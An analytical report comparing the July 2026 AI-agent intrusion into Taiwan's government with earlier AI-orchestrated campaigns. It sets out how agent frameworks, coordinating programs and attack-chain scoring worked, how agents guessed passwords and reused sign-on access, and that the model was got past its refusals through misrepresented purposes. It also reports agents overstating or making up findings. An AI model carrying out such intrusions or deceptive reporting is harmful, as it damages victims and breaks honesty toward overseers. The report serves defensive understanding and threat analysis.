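# The July 2026 AI attack on Taiwan's government compared with earlier AI-run intrusions

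## What makes an intrusion AI-orchestrated, and how to compare cases

An intrusion is an unauthorized entry into someone else's computer systems, usually to spy, steal data or extort money. Attackers have automated parts of this work for decades, with scanners and scripts that follow fixed steps. Since 2025, some attackers have handed larger parts to AI agents, which are language models that run tools and commands in a loop, using each result to choose the next action. In an AI-orchestrated intrusion, agents carry out many of the steps and decide their order, rather than only advising a person.

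In July 2026 a system of AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems over four days. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) described it as reportedly the first fully autonomous attack on a government. But Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* had already used the phrase "fully automated cyberattack" for an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes people picking the targets and approving the main stages of that campaign, which was run by a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002. So readers can learn little from the label alone about what the people and the software each did.

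### The stages of an intrusion

The usual reference for the stages is ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' methods that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. It sorts methods by the attacker's immediate goal. Version 18 has 14 goals, and version 19 has 15 because MITRE split the goal of evading defenses in two, according to its April *Updates* (2026). The number a report gives therefore depends on the version it uses. Five stages are enough to follow a typical data theft.

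Suppose an attacker wants a bus company's payroll records. The attacker first surveys the target by listing the company's public websites and the software behind them, and notices an old page for editing timetables that still accepts logins. The attacker gains first access by logging in to that page with a weak password. The payroll records aren't in the timetable system, but its settings contain a password for the company's staff directory. Taking that password is credential theft. The attacker uses it to sign in to the directory and then to the payroll server. This is lateral movement, which means going from one compromised system or account to others inside the same network. The last step is exfiltration, which means copying the data out of the victim's systems.

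In real intrusions, the middle stages usually repeat, sometimes dozens of times, because each new server needs its own survey and may hold more passwords. An attacker has to remember which password opened what, and agents have had trouble with this. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), a review of research systems, lists planning errors and loss of context as the main ways offensive agents fail.

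An operation is end-to-end if it covers every stage from the first survey to the theft or damage, but many operations do not. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* notes that an operator may break in by hand and pass the rest to an agent, or may have the agent run the whole intrusion. The security company classifies both as AI-orchestrated intrusions.

### Model, framework and coordinating program

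News reports often fail to distinguish three layers of software. The underlying model, such as Claude or DeepSeek, does the reasoning. It takes in and produces text, and cannot access a network on its own. The agent framework, such as Claude Code, Hermes or OpenClaw, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and tasks. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* describes the basic cycle. The model outputs either a reply to the user or a request to use a tool. The framework carries out each request and returns the result to the model, until the model produces a reply.

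An operator may add a coordinating program above these. It divides the job into parts, starts an agent (a sub-agent) for each, stores what the sub-agents find and determines when a stage is over. At the bus company, the coordinating program might start one sub-agent for each website. The framework would submit the login attempts, and the model would read the message "account locked" and propose another way in.

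Both of the best-known cases had all three layers. GTG-1002 used Claude inside Claude Code, with the attackers' own program tracking progress and managing the move between phases. In Taiwan, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the operator combined Hermes and OpenClaw and added decision engines that could coordinate up to eight sub-agents at a time. The layers are still easy to confuse. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a news item on GTG-1002, for example, calls Claude Code a "model".

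The distinction affects how autonomous an attack is. If the coordinating program has a fixed order of stages written into it, then a person made some of the decisions in advance. The distinction also affects how dangerous an attacker is. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, expect the software surrounding the model, which they call scaffolding, to come to distinguish the most dangerous actors more than the techniques those actors ask a model for. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* makes a similar point about the GTG-1002 campaign: with the right scaffolding, a general-purpose model and ordinary security tools can do much of the work of an advanced intrusion team.

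Even a correct product name does not prove which model did the reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal group that sold cheap "Claude" access and silently sent its customers' traffic to a different model. An attacker who bought from such a reseller could leave files full of references to Claude without ever having used it.

### Advice, execution and choice

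AI can take part in an intrusion in at least three ways, which differ in who does the work and who decides the next step. It can advise an attacker, who asks how to search a timetable system for passwords and then does the search by hand. It can carry out instructions, as when the attacker tells an agent to search that system and report back, then decides what to do with the result. It can also choose its own next step, as when the attacker asks for the payroll records and the agent works out that it needs the directory password and where to use it.

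Sophos has published a version of this gradient with slightly different boundaries. In "AI-generated" attacks, a model produces something, such as a script or a fake website, and a person takes over. In "AI-augmented" attacks, a model strengthens an existing method while the method is in use, as when malware queries a model for its commands. In "AI-orchestrated" attacks, the AI performs the actions, and a person starts or oversees them.

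A program can act without a person and still make no choices, as when a script tries a thousand passwords overnight. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) calls this automation and uses "autonomy" only for systems that reason about their approach and adjust it as they go.

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69 percent used Claude to develop tools such as malware, which is mostly preparation. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement. The sample leaves out accounts with too little detail to classify and any that Anthropic never caught. AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations in the company's September 2026 report, but Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, so they do not show that most misuse now looks like this.

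### Five questions for every case

A single word like "autonomous" covers several separate decisions. It helps to take them one at a time.

1. Who sets the target? A person may name one organization, or may name a whole industry and let the agents pick.
2. Who chooses the next step? This is the decision that follows each result, such as what to try after a login fails.
3. Who approves each new stage? An approval point is a moment at which the operation waits for a person to allow the next stage.
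4. Who runs the commands? A person may copy them from a chat window, or the framework may run them directly.
5. Who corrects errors? An agent may diagnose its own failed command, or it may stall until somebody steps in.

In the bus company example, an operator types in the company's name and the words "payroll records" on Monday evening. Agents survey the websites overnight. At seven in the morning the coordinating program stops and shows the operator a summary with three possible ways in. The operator reads it for five minutes and approves one. The agents get in, find the directory password and stop again until the operator allows them to use it. One account locks, and the agents find a way around it without help. By evening they have reached the payroll server, and the operator picks the files to copy.

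That operation is end-to-end. AI agents worked through every stage, ran every command, chose the steps within each stage and corrected their own errors. A person still spent perhaps fifteen minutes setting the target and approving three stages. Without those approvals, the operation would cover the same stages, but the answer to the third question would change completely. The claim that "AI did more than 90 percent of the work" would be true with or without them.

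Of the published scales of autonomy, the one in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) comes closest to fitting such cases. It runs from L0, where a person performs the action, to L4, where the machine acts and people find out afterwards or not at all. At L2 a person approves each action, and at L3 a person sets limits in advance, supervises and can stop the machine. The bus company theft falls somewhere between L2 and L3, since the operator approved whole stages of many actions each. The scale also fits imperfectly because it is meant for legitimate security work, and its L3 covers only reversible actions with limited consequences, while the theft of payroll records can't be reversed.

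Level numbers also mean different things on different scales. *Cybersecurity AI* has six levels, adapted from those for self-driving cars. *CAI Fluency* (2025) uses the same six and calls Level 3 "semi-automated", meaning that the system can run complete attack sequences, but only in specific, well-defined scenarios. *A Survey on Agentic Security* uses its own scale, places 39 of 47 offensive research systems at Level 3, and reports that offensive systems largely operate without human approval. Securify's *COAST* proposes another scale, on the grounds that the industry has not agreed on one. Until it does, the five answers are more informative than a level number.

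In June 2026, Guru and colleagues noted that MITRE's ATT&CK framework had no entries for agents that sequence an attack or change plans in real time. MITRE added AI-enabled techniques to the framework in October (*Updates*, 2026).

### Measures of speed

Speed is the other common basis for comparing cases, and there are several ways to measure it. Total duration is the time from the first action to the last, including any waiting. A four-day operation might contain three hours of activity, with the agents waiting for a person or doing nothing the rest of the time. Time per stage leaves out much of that waiting, but it depends on where an investigator draws the line between stages.

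Three durations in Anthropic's September 2026 report cannot be compared directly because they measure different things. One attacker took about three hours to go from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems, which was only part of a break-in. In another case, attackers spent about 34 hours collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens that belonged to over 40 organizations. A different group's whole campaign, against roughly thirty AI companies, took about four days. Dividing four days by thirty would not give the time per break-in, because agents can work on several targets at once and an attack may not succeed.

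Error recovery time is the time between a failed action and a working replacement. It is probably the best of these measures for showing that something is reading the results and adapting, but it varies greatly with the error. A fast fix for a mistyped setting is weak evidence of how the same agent would cope with an unfamiliar network.

Requests per second measures pace at a given moment. Anthropic reported multiple operations per second at the peak of the GTG-1002 campaign and took this as proof that a model was acting autonomously. Such a rate rules out a person typing every command. It is weaker evidence on the other four questions, because an ordinary scanner without AI can go much faster, and agents that send requests rapidly for an hour may have first waited hours for permission to start.

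### Three kinds of evidence

Most public knowledge of these intrusions comes from one company per case. What that company could observe limits what anyone can conclude.

A model provider's logs record what the operator asked and what the model produced, so they are the most direct evidence of who chose each step. But they cover only that provider's model. Anthropic acknowledged in its GTG-1002 report that "we only have visibility into Claude usage", which leaves out other models and anything the attackers discussed among themselves. A provider also learns about the victim's network mostly from what the agent reports, and in that campaign Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made data up. If attackers use stolen access keys, the logs can also point to the wrong customer. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a hacktivist campaign that ran entirely on stolen keys for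 a month, with its traffic mixed into that of the keys' rightful owners.

A recovered workspace is a set of files and logs that the attackers left exposed and investigators collected. It is the richest of the three because it can hold the operator's instructions, the agents' notes and some of the stolen data. But it contains only what was on that machine. An approval that the operator gave by phone or in another program would not appear in it, and the presence of a tool does not prove that the attackers used it. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* reports that a remote-control program was running on the attackers' server, but the recovered files neither confirmed nor ruled out its use against the ministry.

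A defender's monitoring shows what reached the victim's systems and when, and is the best evidence of damage. Some defenders also run decoy systems to attract attackers and record what they do. Neither kind of record shows directly who or what sent a command, so the defender has to infer an AI agent's involvement from the pace or style of the activity, or from how errors were handled. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) warns that AI assistance is often "invisible in telemetry" (the activity data that security products collect). Sophos could demonstrate AI assistance in one case because the attackers had left their development framework on a device the company could examine.

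Outsiders can check some of this if the investigator publishes indicators of compromise, technical traces such as an address or a file that others can use to look for the same attacker. A report on the break-ins at Mexican government agencies included such indicators, and Trend Micro matched them to a group it was already tracking. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 contains no indicators.

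## The Taiwan operation of July 2026

Most of what outsiders know about the Taiwan operation comes from an archive of files from the attackers' workspace, which Dream, an Israeli security company, found on the internet. Dream published its analysis on August 12, 2026, as *Inside a Multi-Agent AI Framework Used to Compromise Government Entities in Asia*. The archive holds 1,395 files and takes up a little over 160 megabytes. The files include survey results, stolen data, the agents' own reports and plans for what to do next, according to *ИИ-агенты взломали 85 правительственных аккаунтов Тайваня за четыре дня* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site. Dream could use them to retrace the operation almost step by step.

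Dream did not name the victim, but a person familiar with the attack told the Financial Times that it was Taiwan, according to Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI-assisted attack the next day. Tenable pointed out in August that only Dream had published a technical analysis of the archive, so the details of how the system worked depend on one company's reading. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Dream as a firm of about 350 people, founded in 2023, that works with governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Its strategy chief, Amir Becker, used the announcement to warn that governments aren't ready for autonomous AI. Dream therefore had a commercial reason to present the case as dramatically as the files allowed, though that doesn't make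 its findings wrong.

The operation ran from July 1 to July 4 in 12 waves, or about one every eight hours if the attackers spaced them evenly. The four days include any time the agents spent idle. SecureWorld reports that Taiwan's monitoring units noticed unusual activity during July and that the ministry began issuing warnings on July 20, 16 days after the last wave.

### How the system divided the work

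The attackers built their system from two free frameworks for AI agents and some decision software of their own. One framework, OpenClaw, connects a model of the user's choice to lasting memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging channels, according to *Agents of Chaos*, nanofaroque's summary of a laboratory study of such agents. The other, Hermes, has many of the same features. Either can keep a model working on a task for hours, and either could have run the sub-agents in this operation, so it is hard to tell from their names which did what.

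The added software kept a list of possible routes into the government's systems, scored them and sent sub-agents to the ones with the best scores. The coordinating program in the bus company example had the same job, but it followed a fixed order of stages, while this software could reorder its work after each result.

In each wave the system launched up to eight sub-agents at once, each with its own target or technique. One might guess passwords on a staff website while another read the code of a public portal and a third tested an interface at a different agency. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT gives the example of one agent that checks another's findings and a third that looks for new techniques after a first approach fails. A dead end therefore holds up only one sub-agent, whereas it would hold up a lone intruder's whole operation.

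Accounts of the operation consistently give 12 waves and a maximum of eight sub-agents at a time. The agents' reports identify them by letter, from A to Q, which makes 17 labels. One wave of eight and eleven waves of one would already need 19, so if every wave had at least one lettered agent, the system must have reused some letters, and "17 agents" would be a poor description of the operation. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN gave a figure of 81 agents in its report *「前所未有」AI自主網攻！台灣85政府帳號、核安機關遭駭*. Twelve waves of up to eight would allow at most 96 launches, so 81 is possible as a count of launches, but it may also be a slip for 8.

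### From one portal to 21 systems

The agents began the survey at a single government web portal. The code that a modern website sends to a visitor's browser usually contains the addresses of the other services the site uses. The agents downloaded the portal's code and extracted these addresses, along with the settings for single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many sites. They used the settings to work out the structure of the national sign-on system, including its six divisions and every login method it supported. This led them from the portal to 21 connected government systems.

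*Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) says that the agents mapped 21 systems. Mapping a system means recording where it is and how it handles logins, which doesn't require getting in. Much of the information in this case was available to any visitor who knew where to look. News reports are often less careful and list the 21 systems next to the 85 cracked accounts, which makes it easy to read both as break-ins.

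The portal's code also linked to a public documentation site that hosted the guide for developers connecting their software to the national sign-on system. The agents followed the link, copied the guide, downloaded two sample projects and reviewed their code for flaws. Tenable writes that Dream considered the choice to follow the link fully autonomous. The attackers may not have known that the site existed.

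The review of the sample code found one weakness of a common type, in which a hostile page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Neither that nor anything else in the code produced a confirmed way in. According to Tenable, the breaches came from faults on the government's servers that standard testing from the outside can find. Reading unfamiliar source code for hidden mistakes was the part of the operation that looked most like the work of an expert, but it contributed nothing to the theft, while guessing passwords contributed a great deal.

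### How the agents got in

Antipov, Lagonsin and SecureWorld each describe several of the weaknesses, and their lists largely agree. Put together, they come to seven classes.

| Class of weakness | What it gave the agents |
|---|---|
| Staff information available without a login | Employees' names, for use in guessing passwords, and some of the personnel records |
| Predictable passwords based on employee numbers | 85 working accounts |
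| Developers' test interfaces left on a live site | Logged-in sessions without a password |
| Login tokens accepted without a check of their signature | A way to forge a login at one government interface |
| A user database with no login in front of it | Access to an agency's user data |
| Single sign-on with no second check | Entry to an internal system from 84 of the 85 accounts |
| Unrestricted file uploads | A file on the server that the agents could not run |

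The agents' most important method was guessing passwords on a staff portal. Several government services gave out information about employees to anyone who asked, and the agents based their guesses on the names they found. The portal had a CAPTCHA, a distorted image that visitors have to read to prove they are human, but ordinary text-recognition software could read it. After several rounds of guesses, the agents had access to 85 accounts.

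The staff portal shared its login with other internal systems, so an account cracked on the portal could also open those systems. The agents tried the 85 cracked accounts there, and 84 opened an agency's internal information system without a second password, a code from a phone or confirmation by the account's owner. That system contained management dashboards, equipment records and personnel statistics.

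The 84 successes were largely one method repeated, because the internal system accepted any account that the staff portal had accepted. Once this had worked for one account, the agents had good reason to expect it to work for nearly all of them. The flaw was in the link between the two systems, and one extra check there would have stopped most or all of the 84.

The agents also had one recorded failure. They found an interface that accepted any file and used it to upload a web shell, a small program that lets an attacker run commands through a website. A separate login check prevented it from running. The system logged the failure and moved its sub-agents to other routes. Lagonsin reports that the attackers did establish lasting access to one government web application, presumably by other means.

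None of the seven weaknesses was a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. Tenable adds that no single entry in the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities accounts for the campaign. The catalog covers faults in products that many customers use, such as a brand of firewall. These weaknesses were mostly mistakes in how one government had built and configured its own sites, so there was no update to install. The agents did discover test interfaces that did not appear in any documentation, but the mistakes they found were of already familiar types.

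Skilled human intruders could have done all of this, and Becker conceded as much when he told Lagonsin's publication that such an operation used to take a sophisticated team and months of work. His comparison is a vendor's estimate, and nobody has timed a human team on the same systems. Eight sub-agents working day and night plausibly did more in four days than a few people would have, but any figure for the difference would be a guess.

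### What the attackers took

Antipov gives the fullest list of losses. The attackers copied more than 2,500 personnel records (2,564 according to Exploring ChatGPT and Tenable), one agency's complete user database, login details for six internal databases and information about the layout of the internal network. They also had seven secret keys that government applications use to identify themselves to the sign-on system. The government had replaced all seven before Dream analyzed the archive.

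The working logins for six databases may be more valuable than the personnel records, which get most of the attention because they come with a number. A few thousand staff records are useful for impersonating officials or choosing whom to target next, but the logins could expose far more, depending on what the databases contain. Antipov's list includes the logins but no data from inside those databases, so the attackers either had not used the logins yet or had used them somewhere the archive doesn't cover.

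Some of the records were also stolen through interfaces that required no login. Taking them required finding the right address and sending requests to it. This theft is still a serious loss for the people in the files, but it is weak evidence of what AI agents can do against a defended system.

### The nuclear safety agency and the energy companies

After the government portals, the agents targeted the government's technology suppliers, a government email system, Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Accounts conflict about what the agents did there.

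Reports differ on whether the attackers got into the nuclear agency and the energy companies. SETN's headline says the nuclear agency was hacked. Lagonsin, whose article follows Dream's announcement closely, writes that the operation "moved into" the agency and the companies, and Tenable writes that it expanded to "reach" them. ETTV America's *傳中國駭客殺進台灣 首見「 AI全程自主網攻」入侵政府系統*, which relays the Financial Times, is more cautious and says the attackers apparently widened their targets to include these organizations. Ynetnews' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the nuclear agency and the justice ministry among the campaign's targets.

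The detailed accounts describe scanning. SecureWorld writes that the system moved on to scan these organizations for the same kinds of exposure it had found at the government portals. Antipov writes that the agents scanned them in parallel for open administration pages, configuration errors and usable vulnerabilities. Exploring ChatGPT, citing Dream's report, also calls the later expansion reconnaissance. Antipov's list of losses does not identify any item as coming from the nuclear agency or an energy company.

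The agents therefore most likely scanned the nuclear agency and the energy companies but did not break into them during the four days. "Moved into" and "reach" are loose enough to describe a scan, though headlines could easily report either as a hack. The archive can't rule out a later break-in from another machine. The difference matters for how serious the incident was, because any organization with a website is scanned constantly, while a breach at a nuclear regulator would have been the most alarming fact in the case.

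### How the system scored its options

By the end, the system was tracking 14 attack chains. An attack chain is a sequence of steps that would lead from outside the network to something worth stealing, like the bus company route from the timetable page to the payroll server. The system had only eight sub-agents at a time, so it needed a way to prioritize the chains.

SecureWorld describes a two-layer scoring model, which it calls Bayesian. A Bayesian method starts with an estimate of how likely a claim is to be true and revises it as evidence comes in. The size of the revision depends on how often the same evidence would turn up if the claim were false. In the first layer, the system rated its confidence in each finding, using evidence such as a positive result from a scanning tool or a manual confirmation. In the second, it rated whole chains.

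SecureWorld's description of the second layer needs a small repair. It has the system multiplying the fraction of steps already confirmed by the estimated probability of an insurmountable blocker. Taken literally, this would give a better score to a chain that was more likely to fail. The second number is almost certainly the probability that no such blocker exists, which gives:

score = (confirmed steps ÷ total steps) × (1 − probability of a blocker)

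In an invented example of how the two layers would fit together, a sub-agent estimates the chance that the bus company's timetable page has a fault that lets people in without a password. Out of 1,000 similar pages, 200 have the fault, so the starting estimate is 20 percent. A scanning tool flags 160 of the faulty pages (80 percent) but also wrongly flags 160 of the 800 sound ones (20 percent). Half of all flagged pages are therefore faulty, so when the tool flags the timetable page, the estimate rises from 20 to 50 percent.

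A second sub-agent then tests the page directly. This test succeeds on 90 percent of faulty pages and, by chance, on 5 percent of sound ones. Of the 320 flagged pages, it would succeed on 144 faulty ones and 8 sound ones, so a success raises the probability that a page is faulty to 144 out of 152, or about 95 percent. The system then marks the finding as confirmed.

The page is one step in a chain of four. Suppose three are now confirmed. The system puts the chance of an insurmountable blocker at 20 percent, because the staff directory might require a code from an employee's phone. The chain's score is 0.75 × 0.80, or 0.60. A rival chain through the company's email has one of three steps confirmed and a 10 percent chance of a blocker, for a score of 0.30. Most sub-agents go to the first chain. Then one of them finds that the directory does require a code. The chance of a blocker rises to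 90 percent, the first chain's score falls to 0.075, and the email chain becomes the priority.

That is roughly how the real system behaved after the failed upload, when it sent its sub-agents elsewhere. The rule is crude, though. A chain with three easy steps confirmed and one very hard step left would still score 0.75 before any allowance for blockers, so the score is not a true probability of success. The rule also favors chains that are nearly finished. A new idea with no confirmed steps scores zero however promising it is, so something else in the system must have given new ideas a first try. The estimate of a blocker probably came from the language model, in which case the score was only as reliable as the model's guesses.

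SecureWorld presents one result as a validation of the method. The system calculated a 99 percent chance of success before it used the cracked accounts on the internal systems, and 84 of the 85 accounts (98.8 percent) then worked. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because under the rule above, a chain can't score 99 percent unless practically every step is already confirmed. Even nine confirmed steps out of ten would cap the score at 90. So the login had probably already worked on at least one account, and the system was predicting that it would keep working. The two percentages also measure different things, since the first is the chance that a route works at all and the second is the share of accounts that got through it.

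The success of one chain with a very high score can't show that the scores are reliable. A fairer test would compare the scores of all 14 chains with their outcomes, to see whether chains that scored around 60 percent succeeded about 60 percent of the time, although 14 is a small sample.

### Research sessions and repeated checks

When a route failed, the system could start a process labelled "Learning Cycle" in its logs. Agents searched vulnerability databases, the code-sharing site GitHub and security publications for techniques that suited the software the government used. The system then updated its plan, and the next wave of sub-agents tried the techniques found.

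Tenable regards this as real adaptation rather than a script with many branches, because the agents looked up techniques as they went instead of depending on a set the attackers had loaded in advance. That seems right, but the word "learning" needs qualifying, because the accounts describe changes to the plan and to the information the agents had available, and do not describe any retraining of the model. It is also unclear how much the sessions contributed, since the successful routes relied on faults as ordinary as guessable passwords.

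The checking system may have mattered more. Language models often report success when there is none, and Anthropic saw Claude do this repeatedly in the GTG-1002 campaign. In an operation with many sub-agents the problem can spread, because one agent's false report becomes the starting point for several others. *Chinese-Speaking Hackers Use Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek AI Agents* (Kathir, 2026) describes this happening in a separate campaign against government and other targets in Asia. The campaign's coordinating program, SecFlow, accepted a mistaken report of a vulnerability, and the agents then ran more than 27 follow-up tests, all of which failed.

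The Taiwan system guarded against this by having separate agents recheck each finding, which had to pass six rounds of verification before it counted as confirmed. The system discarded seven false positives. In one, an agent reported an apparent way to send commands to a government database through a web form, because the response was delayed, which can be a sign of that type of flaw. Later tests traced the delay to a slow email server.

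The seven discarded errors are encouraging for the attackers, but judging the checks also requires knowing how many errors got through. A mistake that survived all six rounds would appear in the archive as a confirmed finding. The rounds are labeled independent in the logs, but that may be an overstatement. If the same model did the finding and the checking, it could make the same misjudgment twice. A new test that produces new evidence, like the one that exposed the slow email server, is more useful than another agent's opinion of the old evidence. Still, the stolen records and the 84 accounts prove that the most important findings were real and that the checks did not stop the system from acting on them.

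### Which model did the reasoning

Nobody has publicly identified the underlying model. Antipov reports that Dream's researchers tried and could not. Some coverage suggests otherwise, mainly because it confuses agents, frameworks and models.

The attackers assembled the hacking tool, which ran up to eight sub-agents in a wave. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* incorrectly says in its subheading that eight AI models assembled it. A single model can run as eight agents at the same time, much as one person can talk to the same chatbot in eight browser tabs, so the system may have used one model or several.

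The same article's title calls the attack "fully open source". That is true of Hermes and OpenClaw, whose code anyone can download and change, but the model may not have been open, because both frameworks run on a model that the user supplies. *Agents of Chaos* summarizes a study in which researchers ran six OpenClaw agents on two models: Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, and Claude Opus 4.6, which is available only through Anthropic and its partners. The use of OpenClaw alone therefore doesn't show which model an agent ran on.

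SecFlow shows the same thing in a real attack. Kathir reports that its operators could switch between Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek without changing how they assigned tasks. Investigators know this because the files they recovered included the settings. Dream also had a large workspace, but apparently nothing in it settled the question.

Two other clues do not show which model the attackers used. Lagonsin writes that they used "public AI models", and SecureWorld describes the models as open-source. "Public" could mean a model that anyone can download, but it could equally mean a commercial service that anyone can sign up for. It is hard to see how Dream could have known that the model was open without knowing which model it was. Tenable names DeepSeek alongside Hermes and OpenClaw in a passage about tools that several attackers had in common, but its evidence for DeepSeek comes from a different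 operator, who also used Hermes and has no known connection to the Taiwan attack.

The model's behavior also does little to show whether it was open or commercial. It refused some of the work until the attackers misrepresented the work's purpose. Developers train both kinds of model to refuse requests to attack other people's systems, so one would expect either to refuse.

The model's identity matters to the investigation as well as to its developer's reputation. If the attackers used a commercial service, its provider may still have logs and could close their accounts, but no provider would be involved if they ran a downloaded model on their own machines. Until the model is identified, investigators don't know whether such logs exist, and the recovered workspace remains the only detailed record of what the attackers told the agents to do.

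## Whether the Taiwan operation was fully autonomous

Dream and the Taiwanese government give accounts of the operation that seem incompatible. Dream says AI agents ran the intrusion themselves, while the Ministry of Digital Affairs says hackers combined manual work with agents. Some reports repeat both versions without comment. The Taipei Times said in an editorial that this was believed to be the first disclosed fully autonomous attack on a government, then a few paragraphs later called it a hybrid of manual operations, conventional hacking and AI agents.

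### The case for full autonomy

Dream bases its case for autonomy on choices the agents made during the four days. They found and copied the sign-on guide for developers, gave up on the failed upload and looked up new techniques when a route stopped working. Amir Becker, Dream's strategy chief, called the system an attacker that "strategizes, learns, and adjusts on its own". CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* describes up to eight agents carrying out intrusions and deciding what to do next without human intervention.

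The best-known outside supporter of this view is Kenny Huang, chair of the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages Taiwan's internet domain names. He told CNN that this was believed to be the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack against a government, and that AI had gone from helping human hackers with parts of the job to playing the main role.

Huang's claim is narrower than many of the headlines because it covers only disclosed attacks on governments. CNN doesn't report that he had examined the recovered archive, so his view is best taken as an expert's reading of Dream's findings, not as independent confirmation of them.

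Other accounts are more guarded. Lagonsin writes that the campaign "appears to be one of the first documented cases" of agents breaching a government on this scale. SecureWorld put "Confirmed Fully Autonomous" in its headline, but the article describes "minimal human steering", which implies some human involvement. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* cites the case as evidence that "near- and fully-autonomous" attacks now occur, but does not specify which kind this was.

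### What the ministry confirmed, and when

Dream dates the attack to July 1–4. The ministry said only that its monitoring units detected an "abnormal attack" on government agencies in July, and that the National Institute of Cyber Security began issuing alerts on July 20. Dream and the Financial Times published their accounts on August 12, and the ministry released its statement the next morning.

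The government knew about an attack at least 23 days before the public did. Officials had probably noticed it themselves, unless Dream warned them privately in July. The alerts came well before Dream published its findings, and the government had already replaced the seven stolen keys when Dream analyzed the archive. CNN and the Taipei Times both credit Dream with discovering the attack first, which is therefore doubtful, though Dream may well have been the first to find the attackers' workspace.

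The victims may not have noticed the attack quickly. Agencies covered by Taiwan's cybersecurity law must report an incident within an hour, according to 謝's *數發部：AI助駭客網攻 十多家企業共800萬筆個資外洩* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The first alert still took 16 days, so either the victims were slow to notice anything wrong, or the institute took time to connect the reports and decide what to tell other agencies.

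The ministry said the hackers used a hybrid approach, combining manual operations with attacks assisted by AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to Blanchard and Satter's Reuters report, the fullest English account of the statement. It also said that the attacks had clear signs of an overseas source, that it had fully investigated the sources, methods and scope, and that the affected bodies had dealt with the incident. According to CNN, the ministry said agents had quickly combined different techniques and exploited weaknesses in secondary systems, making the attacks faster, cheaper and much larger in scale.

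None of this confirms Dream's figures of 85 accounts, 21 systems and 2,500 personnel records. Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's national news agency, attributes them to the Financial Times and not to the ministry in *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days* moves straight from the ministry's description of the method to the stolen passwords and the justice ministry's personnel records, as if officials had confirmed those too. Blanchard and Satter attribute these details to Dream. The "Confirmed" in SecureWorld's headline also overstates what the ministry said, because it confirmed that the attack involved agents but not that it was autonomous.

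The Ministry of Digital Affairs' regular bulletin for July, *資通安全網路月報* (2026), names Hermes as well as OpenClaw among the open-source agents that hackers used against government websites that month. It also says the attacks included a cloud service breach that leaked data. The bulletin is the best official support for Dream's description of the tools. The support would be stronger if the ministry had clearly written the bulletin before August 12, but it covers all of July and may have come out after Dream's report.

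The flaws listed in the bulletin also fit Dream's account poorly. The bulletin lists three kinds that attackers exploited on individual websites: one that lets an outsider slip commands into a database, one that exposes files outside the folder a site is meant to share, and one that allows arbitrary downloads. None is among the seven classes of weakness in accounts of Dream's analysis. The agents suspected one flaw of the first kind, but it was a false alarm.

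The ministry was most likely summarizing several attacks in one sentence, only some of which belonged to the four-day operation. Alternatively, the attackers may have used other machines whose files Dream never saw. Either way, outsiders can't use the bulletin to check Dream's numbers. The bulletin's statistics don't help much either. Agencies reported 145 incidents in July, 62 of them part of drills, and the total was well below July 2025's. A campaign that cracked 85 accounts on one portal might count as a single incident.

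### Whether the two accounts conflict

Part of the dispute depends on how the ministry's statement is translated. The Chinese wording, as reproduced in 謝's *境外駭客發動AI Agent攻擊政府機關 數發部啟動應變聯防* (2026), refers to 駭客操作 (literally "hacker operation") combined with OpenClaw. Reuters translates 駭客操作 as "manual operations" and CNN as "conventional operations". Manual work needs a person at a keyboard, whereas conventional hacking includes scanners and scripts that have run unattended for decades.

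Even if "manual" is right, the ministry did not say what people did or when. They may have logged in to some systems themselves during the four days while the agents attacked others, in which case Dream's account is wrong, or at least incomplete. The ministry may instead have meant building the system and giving it a goal. Or it may have grouped the operation with ordinary break-ins from the same weeks, as its bulletin seems to do. Neither of these last two readings contradicts Dream's account.

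The ministry and Dream also had different evidence. The ministry worked from the victims' systems, so it would have had to infer manual work. Dream's archive would not show a command that somebody typed on another computer. Each could have described its evidence accurately and missed what the other saw.

An unnamed security researcher quoted by The Next Web objects more generally that "there's still a human in there somewhere." That is surely true, since people built the system, gave it a purpose and got the underlying model to cooperate. But people start every attack, so by that standard none could be fully autonomous. It is more useful to ask whether the operation needed anyone after it began. Critics raised a similar objection to Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, but in that case Anthropic itself said that people approved the main stages.

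If Dream's account is even roughly right, the agents seem to have made most of the decisions that a human intruder would otherwise have made, such as which of the 21 systems to try next and when to abandon a route. If so, The Next Web understates their role when it concludes that AI was "an accelerant rather than a replacement" for human hackers, because an accelerant only makes the same people work faster.

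### How far anyone can check Dream's account

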